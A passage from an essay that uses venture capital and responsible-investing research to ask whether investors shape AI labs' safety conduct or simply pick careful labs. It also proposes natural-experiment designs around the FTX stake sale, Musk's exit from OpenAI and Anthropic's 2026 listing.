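Sørensen's solution was to use the other companies and investors in the market. Suppose two equally promising software companies look for money in different years. The first is the best company looking that year, so it gets the most experienced investor. In the second company's year, an even better company gets that investor, and the second company gets a novice. The better company changed who invested in the second company but not how good the second company was. If companies in the first position go public more often than companies in the second, the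 investor's experience must be helping.

A researcher can't see whether two companies are equally promising, so the model has to jointly estimate which investors match with which companies and which companies go public. Sørensen adapted the matching part from a model of how students and colleges choose each other.

He estimated that if an investor with no experience picked companies at random, 15.1 percent of them would go public. For an investor with 225 earlier investments, the figure was 38.9 percent. Influence explained 10 percentage points of the 23.8-point gap, and sorting explained the other 13.8. Attributing the whole gap to influence would therefore make it look more than twice as large as it was. The published article puts sorting at almost twice the size of influence. Because the split differs between versions of the research, it is safer to say that both effects were substantial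 than to rely on either estimate.

The method's weak point is the assumption that other companies affect a start-up only by changing who invests in it. In a boom, more good companies look for money, but going public may also become easier, which could distort the estimate. The data also leave out much of what investors and founders know about each other. Fox, Hsu and Yang (2012), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity in Matching Games with an Application to Venture Capital*, point out that both sides differ in ways that typical matching data don't record. A founder's private attitude to risk would be one example.

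Investor influence doesn't always help the company, either. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2019), in *Venture Capital Contracts*, also used a matching model to account for selection, and found that venture capitalists use their bargaining power to get terms that favour themselves rather than terms that would maximise the start-up's value. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2018), a draft covering more than 10,000 first funding rounds, reported that giving investors board seats lowered a company's value but gave investors a larger share of it. This early result deserves some caution, but it suggests that investors with control rights may use them mainly for their own benefit.

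### Shorter flights to companies already chosen

Bernstein and colleagues looked only at companies that investors had already chosen, and examined what happened when visiting them became easier. This meant they did not have to model how investors and companies matched.

One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City with an investor near Boston, Flagship Ventures. Until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988, the quickest way to fly between the two cities was to change planes in Chicago. Flagship had invested two years earlier, so the new flight couldn't have affected its choice of company, but it did make visits easier. The researchers would use a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change over the same period at companies whose investors had gained no new route.

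The full sample covers 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. A lead investor usually does most of the work of overseeing a company. New routes shortened the round trip between investor and company for 1,131 pairs, by an average of 126 minutes. Afterwards the companies produced 3.1 percent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 percent more citations, a common measure of its importance. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and their chance of either going public or being sold for a substantial price rose by 1.4 points.

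A local boom could produce the same pattern, because airlines add flights to growing cities. So the researchers compared each company with others in the same metropolitan area in the same year. If Salt Lake City was booming in 1988, patents should also have risen at Systemed, a local company whose investor was in New York and already had direct flights. They made a similar comparison at the investor's end, in case Boston was booming. The estimated rise in patents stayed between 3.1 and 3.7 percent with or without these comparisons.

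Other checks support the same conclusion. Patents didn't rise in the year before a new route opened, and most of the effect came 12 to 24 months afterwards. The results held for routes that airlines added because they had merged or opened a new hub, which no start-up could have caused. New routes to investors who were not leading the deal had no detectable effect. This result is especially useful because a company that gained only from better access to a rich city should have gained from those routes too.

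The researchers did not observe the visits but surveyed venture capitalists about them, and almost 90 percent of the 306 who replied agreed that a direct flight would lead to more visits or make it easier to visit when it mattered. Only 14.5 percent of those contacted replied, and all were graduates of the researchers' own universities. When the researchers allowed for booms in particular local industries, the estimates stayed similar, but the effects on listings and sales now fell just short of statistical significance.

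The study also measures something narrower than influence as defined here. It measures how a company changes when its existing investor pays it more attention, not how it would have differed under another investor. Saving two hours on a trip is a small change, so the total effect of having an active investor could be much larger than 3 percent. The study shows that selection isn't the only factor, but it can't measure how large selection is.

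### Start-ups on either side of a funding threshold

Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2014), in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, studied angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies and often advise them. They asked whether a start-up that gets angel money does better than an equally good one that doesn't.

In a draft paper, Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2011) explain how they found comparable start-ups using the confidential records of two angel groups, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston. The records covered companies that pitched to the groups between 2001 and 2006. Members of Tech Coast Angels record whether they are interested in a company before the group decides whether to fund it. Start-ups with 15 to 19 interested members had a 17 percent chance of funding, while those with 20 to 24 had a 38 percent chance. The group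 had no rule about this number, but its members invest together, so a deal needs enough of them to support it.

Whether 18 or 22 people like a pitch is partly luck, so the researchers took start-ups with moderate support and compared those above the jump with those below it. The two groups were similar in size, industry, stage of development and funding sought. Companies from CommonAngels, chosen in a similar way, brought the sample to 130.

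Start-ups above the threshold were about 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to survive for at least four years. They were also more likely to have a patent, and their web traffic grew faster. They went public or sold for a good price slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were no more likely than the others to raise money later. This contrast suggests that advice and contacts helped more than the cash did, but the researchers warn against making too much of it.

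Across all the companies that approached Tech Coast Angels, those the group funded were 56 percentage points more likely to appear in a standard database as having received venture money. Among the companies of similar appeal, the gap was 43 points. Nearly a quarter of the larger gap therefore arose because the group chose more appealing companies, and a comparison that ignored appeal would overstate the effect of its funding.

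The size of the survival effect is hard to believe. Being above the threshold raised a start-up's chance of funding by only about 32 percentage points. If funding alone caused the 22-point rise in survival, it must have raised survival by about 70 points (22 divided by 32), in a sample where roughly two-thirds of companies survived. The sample had 130 companies, and the researchers had to find the threshold in the data, so luck or small differences in quality may explain part of the result. Kerr and colleagues use the threshold only to confirm the direction of the effect. They add that these were two of the largest and most established angel groups in the country, so other angels probably help less.

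### Funds that hold cleaner companies

Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) come closer to the question about AI labs in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, because they ask whether investors who say they care about companies' conduct improve it. They read the documents of 134 mutual funds that call themselves socially responsible. All of these funds claimed to pick well-behaved companies, and 81 percent also claimed to press companies to behave better.

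The researchers tested 18 outcomes between 2010 and 2019. Seven were environmental, including toxic releases, greenhouse gases and investment in reducing pollution. The other eleven were social and covered workplace injuries, employees' reviews of their employers, and the number of women and non-white people on boards. The researchers preferred these measures to the ratings that agencies sell, because agencies often disagree about the same company and some have changed their past ratings.

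The funds did pick better companies. Companies in which responsible funds held a stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference within the sample, emitted roughly half as much per dollar of sales (65 log points less). But the funds chose companies that already behaved well and showed no preference for those that had recently improved, so a dirty company did not attract these funds by becoming somewhat cleaner.

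To find out whether responsible funds changed how companies behaved, Heath and colleagues needed the funds' holdings to grow for a reason unrelated to the companies. They used the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. The stars depend only on a fund's past returns, adjusted for risk, so a tiny difference in returns can put one fund just above a cutoff and another just below. The researchers paired each responsible fund with ordinary funds of similar size and nearly identical returns that had received one star fewer. Investors favoured the funds with the extra star, and the responsible funds ended up with 22.9 percent more assets than the others. The researchers then calculated how much of the new money would have gone to each company if the funds had kept the same mix of shares, and tracked what those companies did.

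Pollution didn't fall, and companies didn't invest more in preventing it. A few social measures improved slightly, including the share of women on boards and three of the seven measures based on employees' reviews. But with 18 independent tests at the usual 5 percent standard, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and none of the improvements remained significant after the researchers corrected for this. Results were no better after two or three years, or for the funds that claimed to press companies to change. The researchers calculated that they could reliably have detected an effect on emissions a little over a quarter the size of the difference due to selection.

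The funds also seemed to make little effort to change companies. More money for responsible funds did not lead to more environmental or social shareholder proposals, even though a shareholder can submit one after owning $25,000 of a company's stock for a year. It also did not lead to more withdrawn proposals, which are often a sign that the company has agreed to something in private.

The study's weak point is that responsible funds together owned an average of only 0.27 percent of each company. Even if all of the funds had grown by 22.9 percent, their combined stake would have risen only to about 0.33 percent. The study is strong evidence that a little more money in such funds doesn't change companies, but it can't show what a responsible investor with a tenth of the shares could do. The researchers also found no link with later changes in emissions at companies where the funds held as much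 as 8 percent, but that result is a simple correlation.

Direct requests may work better than owning shares and waiting. *Active Ownership* (2015), by the finance scholars Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, studied a large investor's private records of its requests that American companies fix environmental, social and governance problems. Most requests failed, but companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to make the changes. Requests on environmental and social matters also succeeded more often when several investors worked together. Heath and colleagues cite later work by the same three scholars as a reason to think responsible funds could have influence.

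This is the best-known evidence that pressing a company can change its conduct, but its design is weaker than that of the star-ratings study. The investor chose which companies to approach and what to ask for, and may have picked requests that managers were already inclined to grant. Share prices also rose after the successful approaches, which suggests that many of the changes were good for business.

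### Why the results can all be true

The investors in these studies had very different amounts of power, put in different amounts of effort, and wanted different things.

| Study | Investor's position | Investor's effort | Who gains from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sørensen | Venture capitalist, with a large stake | Not observed | Company and investor |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Lead investor, often on the board | Probably rises after a new route | Company and investor |
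| Kerr and colleagues | Angels who often advise the company | High | Company and investor |
| Heath and colleagues | Very small stake in a listed company | No sign of more effort | Often employees or neighbours |

Large investors have more power over a company and more reason to use it, because they keep more of the value they add. An investor who owns 20 percent of a start-up gets 20 cents of every dollar she adds to its value. The responsible funds invested in an average company would get about a quarter of a cent between them. Visiting the company is therefore worthwhile for her but not for them.

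An investor's influence also depends on what she asks for. A founder and a venture capitalist both get richer if the company patents a valuable drug or goes public, so the venture capitalist is helping the founder do something he already wants to do. But a cleaner factory may cost the owners money and mostly benefit the people who live nearby, which gives managers a reason to resist the change and investors a reason not to press for it.

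The venture capitalists and the responsible funds differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing the studies can't show which difference matters most. The flights provide the cleanest evidence about effort, because lead investors and the others wanted the same companies to succeed, yet only the lead investors' routes made a difference. None of the four studies isolates the effect of whether the outcome is profitable, so the claim that investors find costly changes harder to get rests more on economic reasoning than on measurement.

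### What carries over to AI labs

Researchers found selection wherever they could measure it. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the gap in Kerr and colleagues' comparison, well over half in Sørensen's, and apparently all of it for the responsible funds. The raw difference between labs with safety-motivated backers and other labs therefore probably overstates what the backers did, but these estimates vary far too much to show how much to subtract. Sørensen's 60 percent comes from comparing experienced investors with inexperienced ones, and nothing suggests that it would also hold for differences in safety between labs whose investors worry about it and labs whose investors don't.

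AI labs combine features that these studies examined separately. They have a few very large investors who can speak directly to the chief executive, as start-ups do, and they can take steps that mostly benefit outsiders at their owners' expense, as the polluting companies can. None of the four studies covers a powerful, hard-working investor who asks a company to give up profit, and there is no clear case of one in the history of AI labs either.

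A large stake may even discourage an investor from asking for a delay. If a delay cut 1 percent from Anthropic's value at its May 2026 price, an investor with 5 percent of the company would lose about $480 million. That investor has more power than a small one to ask for the delay, but would also lose much more from it. The studies of venture capital are therefore better evidence that growth-focused investors can help a lab grow than that safety-motivated investors can restrain it. They don't show that faster growth makes a company careless, because patents and listings don't measure how it handles risk.

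But some safety measures are profitable. A lab that sells to banks may win customers by making its models harder to attack, and an investor who recommends a good head of security is giving the usual help that venture capitalists give. If the evidence from start-ups applies to AI labs at all, it should apply more to this sort of work than to holding back a finished model.

Investors may also have more influence when a company is young. Bernstein and colleagues found that easier visits raised patents about 4.5 times as much at early-stage companies as at later ones. They treat this result as only suggestive, but it makes sense that a founder with 40 employees would have more use for advice than one with 5,000. If Anthropic's backers influenced how it handled risk, they are more likely to have done so in 2021 than in 2026. Open Philanthropy also got its seat at OpenAI early, in 2017, when influence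 was more likely, although the seat isn't known to have changed any decision.

Founder control limits the comparison with venture capital. A lead venture capitalist usually gets the first board seat and has more say than other investors. Amazon and Google have put far more money into Anthropic than any venture capitalist puts into a start-up, but neither has a general vote. The studies of start-ups don't cover leverage through cloud contracts. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round but declined a board seat, which made him more like the investors whose flights made no difference to the start-ups.

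The responsible funds more closely resemble the new buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares, which have been publicly traded since November 2026. A fund that buys a few shares because it admires the company's caution will own a tiny part of it and can't outvote the founders. Heath and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that purchase to change how the company tests its models. A group of funds might have more influence if it made a specific request, especially while Anthropic depends on its reputation for safety, but the founders could still refuse.

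Safety at AI labs would also be harder to measure than pollution. American factories have to report their toxic releases every year in a standard form, so researchers can compare thousands of factories. There is no equivalent record of how long AI labs test their models or how often they delay them. A study could use safety grades instead, but those also reward disclosure, which is the problem Heath and colleagues tried to avoid with ratings.

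## Natural experiments that could separate the explanations

A natural experiment is an event that changes who invests in a lab, or how much power investors have over it, for reasons unrelated to how safely the lab behaves. The new airline routes between investors and start-ups were an example. A similar event at an AI lab could help separate selection from influence.

The event that changes a lab's investors has to come from outside the lab. If an investor sells her shares because she has noticed the founders becoming careless, the lab will probably behave worse after the sale, but her departure didn't cause the decline.

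A test also needs at least one comparison lab whose investors stayed the same, because a new law or a much better model from one company can change how every lab behaves in the same month.

Researchers should choose which outcomes to measure before they see any results. If they choose afterwards among testing times, staff numbers, broken promises and incident reports, they will often find one that moved the way they expected.

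### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Let A₁ and A₂ be the safety conduct of the lab whose investors changed, before and after the event, and let B₁ and B₂ be the average for the other labs. The estimated effect is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

In an invented example, a growth fund buys out a lab's safety-motivated investor, and the lab's score falls from 6 to 5. Over the same period, the other labs' scores fall from 4 to 3.5. The estimated effect of the buyout is (5 − 6) − (3.5 − 4) = −0.5.

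Nobody can observe what the lab would have scored if its investors had stayed, so the method relies on a guess that its score would have fallen by as much as the others, from 6 to 5.5. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the lab's whole drop, from 6 to 5, to the new investor. Comparing the labs only after the event would make the new investor look good, because the lab's score of 5 is better than the others' 3.5.

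Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the labs moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have kept doing so. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. The other labs lost 12.5 percent of their score. If the changed lab would otherwise have lost the same percentage, its score would have fallen to 5.25, and the estimated effect is only −0.25.

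Copying between labs can also make an investor's effect look smaller than it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to believe this, but if he is right, a lab that becomes more careful makes its comparison labs more careful too. If a new investor raises one lab's score by 1 and the others copy enough to gain 0.4, the estimated effect will be 0.6, and it will be smaller still if they copy more.

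### What eight labs can show

Suppose one of eight labs changes investors, and a researcher ranks all eight by how far their safety conduct fell. If the change made no difference and was equally likely to happen at any of the labs, the lab that changed investors would still have the largest fall 1 time in 8, or 12.5 percent.

With eight labs, the probability that a given lab would show the most extreme change by chance is 1 in 8, even if its score fell from 6 to 0. Researchers often want a probability of 5 percent or less before they rule out chance, which would take at least 20 labs. Measuring the eight labs weekly instead of yearly would make their ranking more reliable but wouldn't lower the probability.

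Chance quickly becomes easier to rule out as more labs change investors. If three of eight labs changed investors, there would be 56 possible sets of three, so those labs would have the three largest falls by chance only 1 time in 56, or 1.8 percent. If their falls ranked first, second and fourth, the probability of ranking at least that high by chance would be 2 in 56, or 3.6 percent, because only one other set of ranks is higher. If they ranked first, second and fifth, it would be above 7 percent.

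Researchers can also combine evidence from separate events. If one lab changes investors in 2027 and another in 2029, and each has the largest fall of the eight labs in the year it changes, chance alone would produce both results 1 time in 64. Waiting for several events is therefore better than studying one in more detail.

Testing many outcomes removes this advantage. If a researcher checks five unrelated outcomes after a single event, the changed lab has a 49 percent chance of having the largest fall on at least one of them by luck.

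Real events don't affect labs at random. An investor's bankruptcy, for example, can only affect the labs that investor funded, and those labs may differ from the rest in other ways.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX's collapse comes closest to an outside event. The exchange failed because its managers misused customers' money, which had nothing to do with how Anthropic tested its models. The American Bankruptcy Institute put FTX's stake in Anthropic at about 7.8 percent. In February 2024, a Delaware bankruptcy court allowed the FTX estate to sell the stake to raise money to repay customers.

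In March the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company, bought more than half of those shares for $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. About two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, took 4.5 million of them, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* gives the price as $30 a share in both sales.

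A sovereign investor, trading firms and growth funds replaced a backer connected with effective altruism, while Anthropic's founders stayed. In principle, this change could test whether investors influence how safely a lab behaves.

Anthropic had some influence over the sale, though. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reported that the estate told the court it would sell at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic's own "capital raising efforts", so the timing depended partly on the company's plans. According to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio, Dario and Daniela Amodei could challenge any potential buyer but were not taking part in the talks. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* describes this power more strongly, as a right to reject buyers.

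Anthropic seems to have used its position at least once, to exclude Saudi money from the sale of FTX's stake. *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*, published by The Block, reports that Anthropic's executives cited national security. This and the other accounts rely on the same CNBC report, which cites anonymous sources. If they are right, the founders were choosing their investors even in a bankruptcy sale, so the sale doesn't fully remove the selection problem.

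A larger weakness is that the sale of FTX's shares changed so little for Anthropic. The shares carried no votes, and the proceeds went to the FTX estate. Anthropic had received FTX's $500 million long before. The new owners could therefore influence its conduct only through advice, or if the founders hoped for more money from them later.

Finding no change in Anthropic's conduct would therefore be very weak evidence for selection over influence. Suppose a researcher thinks the two explanations are equally likely. She expects to see no change 95 percent of the time if selection is right, and 90 percent of the time if influence is right, because the shares gave their holders so little power. Seeing no change would raise her probability of selection from 50 to about 51 percent.

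A change would also be hard to interpret. In September 2023 Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and that October Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion. Because this was new money from large partners, it would be a better explanation for any change in 2024 than the resale of some non-voting shares.

The day of FTX's bankruptcy, November 11, 2022, is a better date for a test than the day of the sale, because Anthropic had no say in when it lost an investor who might have advised it or funded it again. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, which makes the effect of losing that investor almost impossible to isolate. Every lab soon came under more pressure to release products, and Anthropic, which had a similar chatbot, may have felt it more than most.

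Amodei seems to think that investors can gain influence. In a memo that leaked in 2025, he proposed a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" from Gulf countries so that they would not gain "leverage" over Anthropic, according to *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Founders who limit investors' terms this way make influence less likely, and harder to detect by comparing a lab's behavior before and after its investors change.

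### Musk's withdrawal from OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and largely stopped donating. If donors who worry about AI make a lab more careful, OpenAI should have become less careful without him.

Musk's departure is hard to use as a natural experiment because he left after a quarrel over control that grew out of OpenAI's need for money to buy computing power. That need would also have pushed OpenAI towards commercial investors if he had stayed. OpenAI could therefore have become more commercial in the year after he left even if losing him had no effect.

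A comparison lab doesn't solve this problem. The obvious one is DeepMind, which already had Google's money and didn't need a new way to pay for computers. The two labs were therefore likely to diverge after 2017 whatever Musk did. With only one comparison lab, OpenAI would also have the larger fall by chance half the time.

The outcomes are also mixed. In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values and came close to AGI first. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it in stages over nine months. It created its profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft first invested that July.

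OpenAI seems to have become more careful without Musk if we count the charter and GPT-2, but less careful if we count the new structure. GPT-2 is the best of these measures because it concerns an actual release, but nobody chose it as a measure in advance. Musk's withdrawal is a poor test of either explanation. It would have been a good one if, say, Tesla's troubles that year had left him too short of money to keep giving.

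### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, and they began trading the next day. Many of the new owners presumably bought shares for the return. The influence view therefore predicts that the company will gradually become less careful, while the selection view predicts that it won't.

But the listing changed several things at once, and their effects don't all go in the same direction. The Class F share gave the founders more formal control just as the new owners arrived, preferred shareholders lost their separate right to elect a director, and the company became much richer. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going*, citing a Financial Times analysis, puts the total raised at around $120 billion and the company's reserves at about $250 billion. The analysis suggests that after raising so much, management may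 not change its priorities much in response to a weak share price.

If Anthropic stays careful, we couldn't tell from this test whether the founders' values haven't changed or whether they could resist pressure from new shareholders because they no longer need the money.

The offering changed the finances of founders and staff as well as the company's ownership. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that employees hold a total of $232 billion in equity. Staff who watch the price of their own shares could make the company less careful even if outside investors did nothing.

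Anthropic also chose the date of its listing. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company moved it from October to November to show its third-quarter results after OpenAI had released Astra. A source told the Journal that Anthropic had set the new date before the public arguments about safety that autumn. That makes it less likely that Anthropic chose the date because of safety, but a company that lists when its business looks strong may also be in a better position to be cautious.

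Other events in the same months could each change how carefully a lab behaves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the listing, and the Democrats had just swept the midterm elections, possibly helped by opposition to data centres, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The summer's hacking incidents had already made several labs pause. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

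### A delay eleven days later

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

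The delay is costly, and it goes further than the prospectus, which thezvi had read a month earlier as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. It counts against the idea that public shareholders immediately make a lab less careful. The shares had closed below their offer price on November 25, so a chief executive trying to please the market would have had reason not to announce a delay then.

Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence about the listing itself. The essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) states only that Anthropic "recently decided" on the delay. Training was due to begin in November, so the company may well have decided before its shares were trading. OpenAI, which is still private, had also paused training and shelved a release that autumn. When a newly listed lab and a private one both slow down, a difference-in-differences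 estimate of the listing's effect is close to zero, and a shared cause, such as the summer's incidents, becomes more likely.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on November 30, the day it announced a six-week delay. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, had told NPR that the stock price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then have reasons to press the company. The rise doesn't refute him, because investors may not have thought the delay would hurt profits, or may have bought for other reasons that day. A proper test would subtract the movement of other AI shares that day, and would make the same comparison for several delays.

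Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although he recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Global News links the gap partly to pressure from investors. But a lab that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait at all would fall behind no matter who owned it, so competition explains the gap at least as well.

### Using the sale dates after the listing

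The months after the listing may provide a better test than the listing itself. Most early holders agreed not to sell immediately, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists when they can. Up to 299 million shares become available on the 27th day after the prospectus, and up to 299 million more on the 48th. Up to 1.7 billion follow two trading days after the company's annual results, and up to 3 billion more after its next quarterly results or on the 180th day, whichever comes first. If the count starts on November 18, the 180th day is May 17, 2027.

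Anthropic set the rules for when shareholders can sell in advance, so it can't move the dates much to suit a particular model release. If its testing periods get shorter as large blocks of shares change hands, and other labs' do not, that would favour the explanation that investors influence safety. But the early dates mainly free employees' shares, not investors', and holders may choose not to sell. The schedule is also public, so the founders could adjust months ahead.

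Index funds offer another natural experiment, because they buy whatever is in their index regardless of how a company behaves. Intropic, a research firm, expects them to buy up to 30 percent of the shares offered by the end of the year, and The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. The test is weak, though, because index funds rarely press companies for anything and can't outvote the founders.

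For these reasons, the listing is a poor test for now, but it will become somewhat more useful by 2028 if researchers start recording the right data immediately.

| Outcome to record | Position in late 2026 | What influence by growth-focused owners would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Days that outside testers have with each model before release | No consistent public record | Fewer days as early backers sell |
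| Start of the next pretraining run | Put back from November to January or later | A start on the planned date even if the security work is unfinished |
| Wait before a new model helps to build its successors | 14 days | No increase, or a cut |
| Technical staff working on safety and security | More than 100 added | A gradual return to other work |
| Time between an incident and its disclosure | Months for some of the 2026 breaches | Longer gaps, especially before results |
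| Access for outside evaluators | Employee-like access promised | Narrower access |

The staff figure comes from Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic hasn't said how many people were doing such work before, so nobody can tell whether the extra 100 are a large increase.

Researchers would need the same records for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They should also write down now how large a change would count and when they will measure it. Scorers could judge each lab's conduct from summaries that omit the lab's name, though they would probably recognise some of the events. Overall safety grades would be a poor substitute, partly because their indicators change from one edition to the next.

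xAI makes a useful second case, because its parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Two newly listed labs out of eight would have the two largest falls by chance 1 time in 28, or 3.6 percent. But both labs' founders kept control, so this pair can test only what new owners do when they have few votes.

### Designs that nobody seems to have tried

Researchers could look for other investors who, like FTX, lost money for reasons outside AI. A fund with most of its wealth in oil or property might have to sell its shares in a lab, or miss the next funding round, if those markets crashed. If the fund was safety-motivated and the lab then shortened its testing while its rivals did not, that would favour the explanation that investors influence labs. If the lab carried on as before under the same founders, that would favour the explanation that investors choose labs that already behave safely, provided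 the fund had a real way to affect decisions, such as a board seat.

The lab would also lose the fund's money, and might hurry because it was short of cash, so the best cases would be those in which another investor quickly supplied the same amount. A crash in AI shares could not separate the explanations, because it would hit the investor and all the labs together.

Competition rulings could separate the effect of an investor's power from the effect of its money. If an authority made a growth-focused investor give up its board seat but let it keep its shares, the lab would have the same cash, founders and rivals, and only the investor's power would change. If the lab then did more safety testing, that would favour the explanation that investors shape how labs behave. No change would favour the explanation that they choose labs that already behave that way, or at least suggest that the board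 seat had not mattered.

Two events came close to being natural experiments. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. An observer attends meetings but can't vote, and Microsoft kept its contracts and most of its leverage, so the change was small. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the request in March 2025. Authorities also tend to act against the most powerful partnerships, so the labs affected may already be under unusual commercial pressure.

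A fund usually acts through one partner, who may die or fall seriously ill without warning. Economists have used the unexpected deaths of leading scientists to measure how much those scientists helped their colleagues. The same method could work for a partner who sat on a lab's board. If a cautious partner dies, a less cautious colleague takes the seat, and the lab starts to release models sooner, that would favour the explanation that investors influence labs. If the timing of releases doesn't change, the founders were probably already deciding it.

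Retirements and resignations are more common but less useful, because a partner may leave after a quarrel about the conduct researchers want to study. This design also measures the effect of an individual partner rather than the fund, and if the successor shares the partner's views, there is no effect to detect. Frontier labs have so few investor directors that suitable cases would be rare, so researchers might have to include smaller AI companies, whose safety decisions matter less and leave fewer records.

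Release dates could provide many more observations. For each model, a researcher would record when outside testers first received it, when the public did, and how many months of cash the lab had left. Suppose one lab releases ten models, four of them in the three months before a funding round closes. There are 210 ways to choose four releases from ten, so the chance that those four would have the shortest testing periods by coincidence is 1 in 210. Because this compares each lab only with itself, lasting differences between founders couldn't explain the result.

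Shorter testing before funding rounds would show that the need for money affects conduct, but not that it matters who the investors are. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to compare labs with different kinds of investors. If testing shortens before rounds at labs with growth-focused investors but not at labs with patient ones, that favours influence. If testing times don't change around funding rounds at any lab, that favours selection. If they shorten at every lab, the need for capital is the better explanation.

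Labs may wait until they have a good model before they raise money, so researchers should give most weight to funding rounds with deadlines set long in advance, such as the end-of-2025 deadline in SoftBank's agreement with OpenAI. For listed companies, researchers could use the dates of quarterly results instead of funding rounds.

Board minutes and court exhibits could show motives that release dates can't. The trial of Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's internal messages public. Two readers could independently go through every passage about a release, a delay or a safety test and mark who first proposed caution, what reasons people gave, and whether the plan changed after an investor spoke.

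The readers would sometimes agree by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose each of them marks 20 percent of passages as mentioning investors, and they agree on 85 out of 100. Marking at random, they would agree on 68 percent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

That is only moderate agreement, so they would need clearer rules before anyone relied on their results.

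If founders usually proposed the delays before any investor spoke, and kept to them when investors objected, that would favour selection. Plans that changed after an investor's comment would favour influence. Drafts that shortened a test because of an approaching funding round would be rare direct evidence that labs adjust in anticipation of investors. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and Musk's case was about a charity's mission, not about testing. Minutes are often brief, and directors who expect a lawsuit write carefully. A complete set of minutes from one lab would be more informative than a larger set of selected messages.

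The outside evaluators now working with Anthropic could avoid some of these problems. METR's researchers have already reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Evaluators could write down each planned release date, the planned tests and the reasons for them as soon as managers settled the plan, and again whenever it changed. There would then be a dated record of any shortened test, even if no investor had said anything. Anthropic would have to let the evaluators publish this record, perhaps after a year or two, and other labs would have to do the same to make comparison possible.
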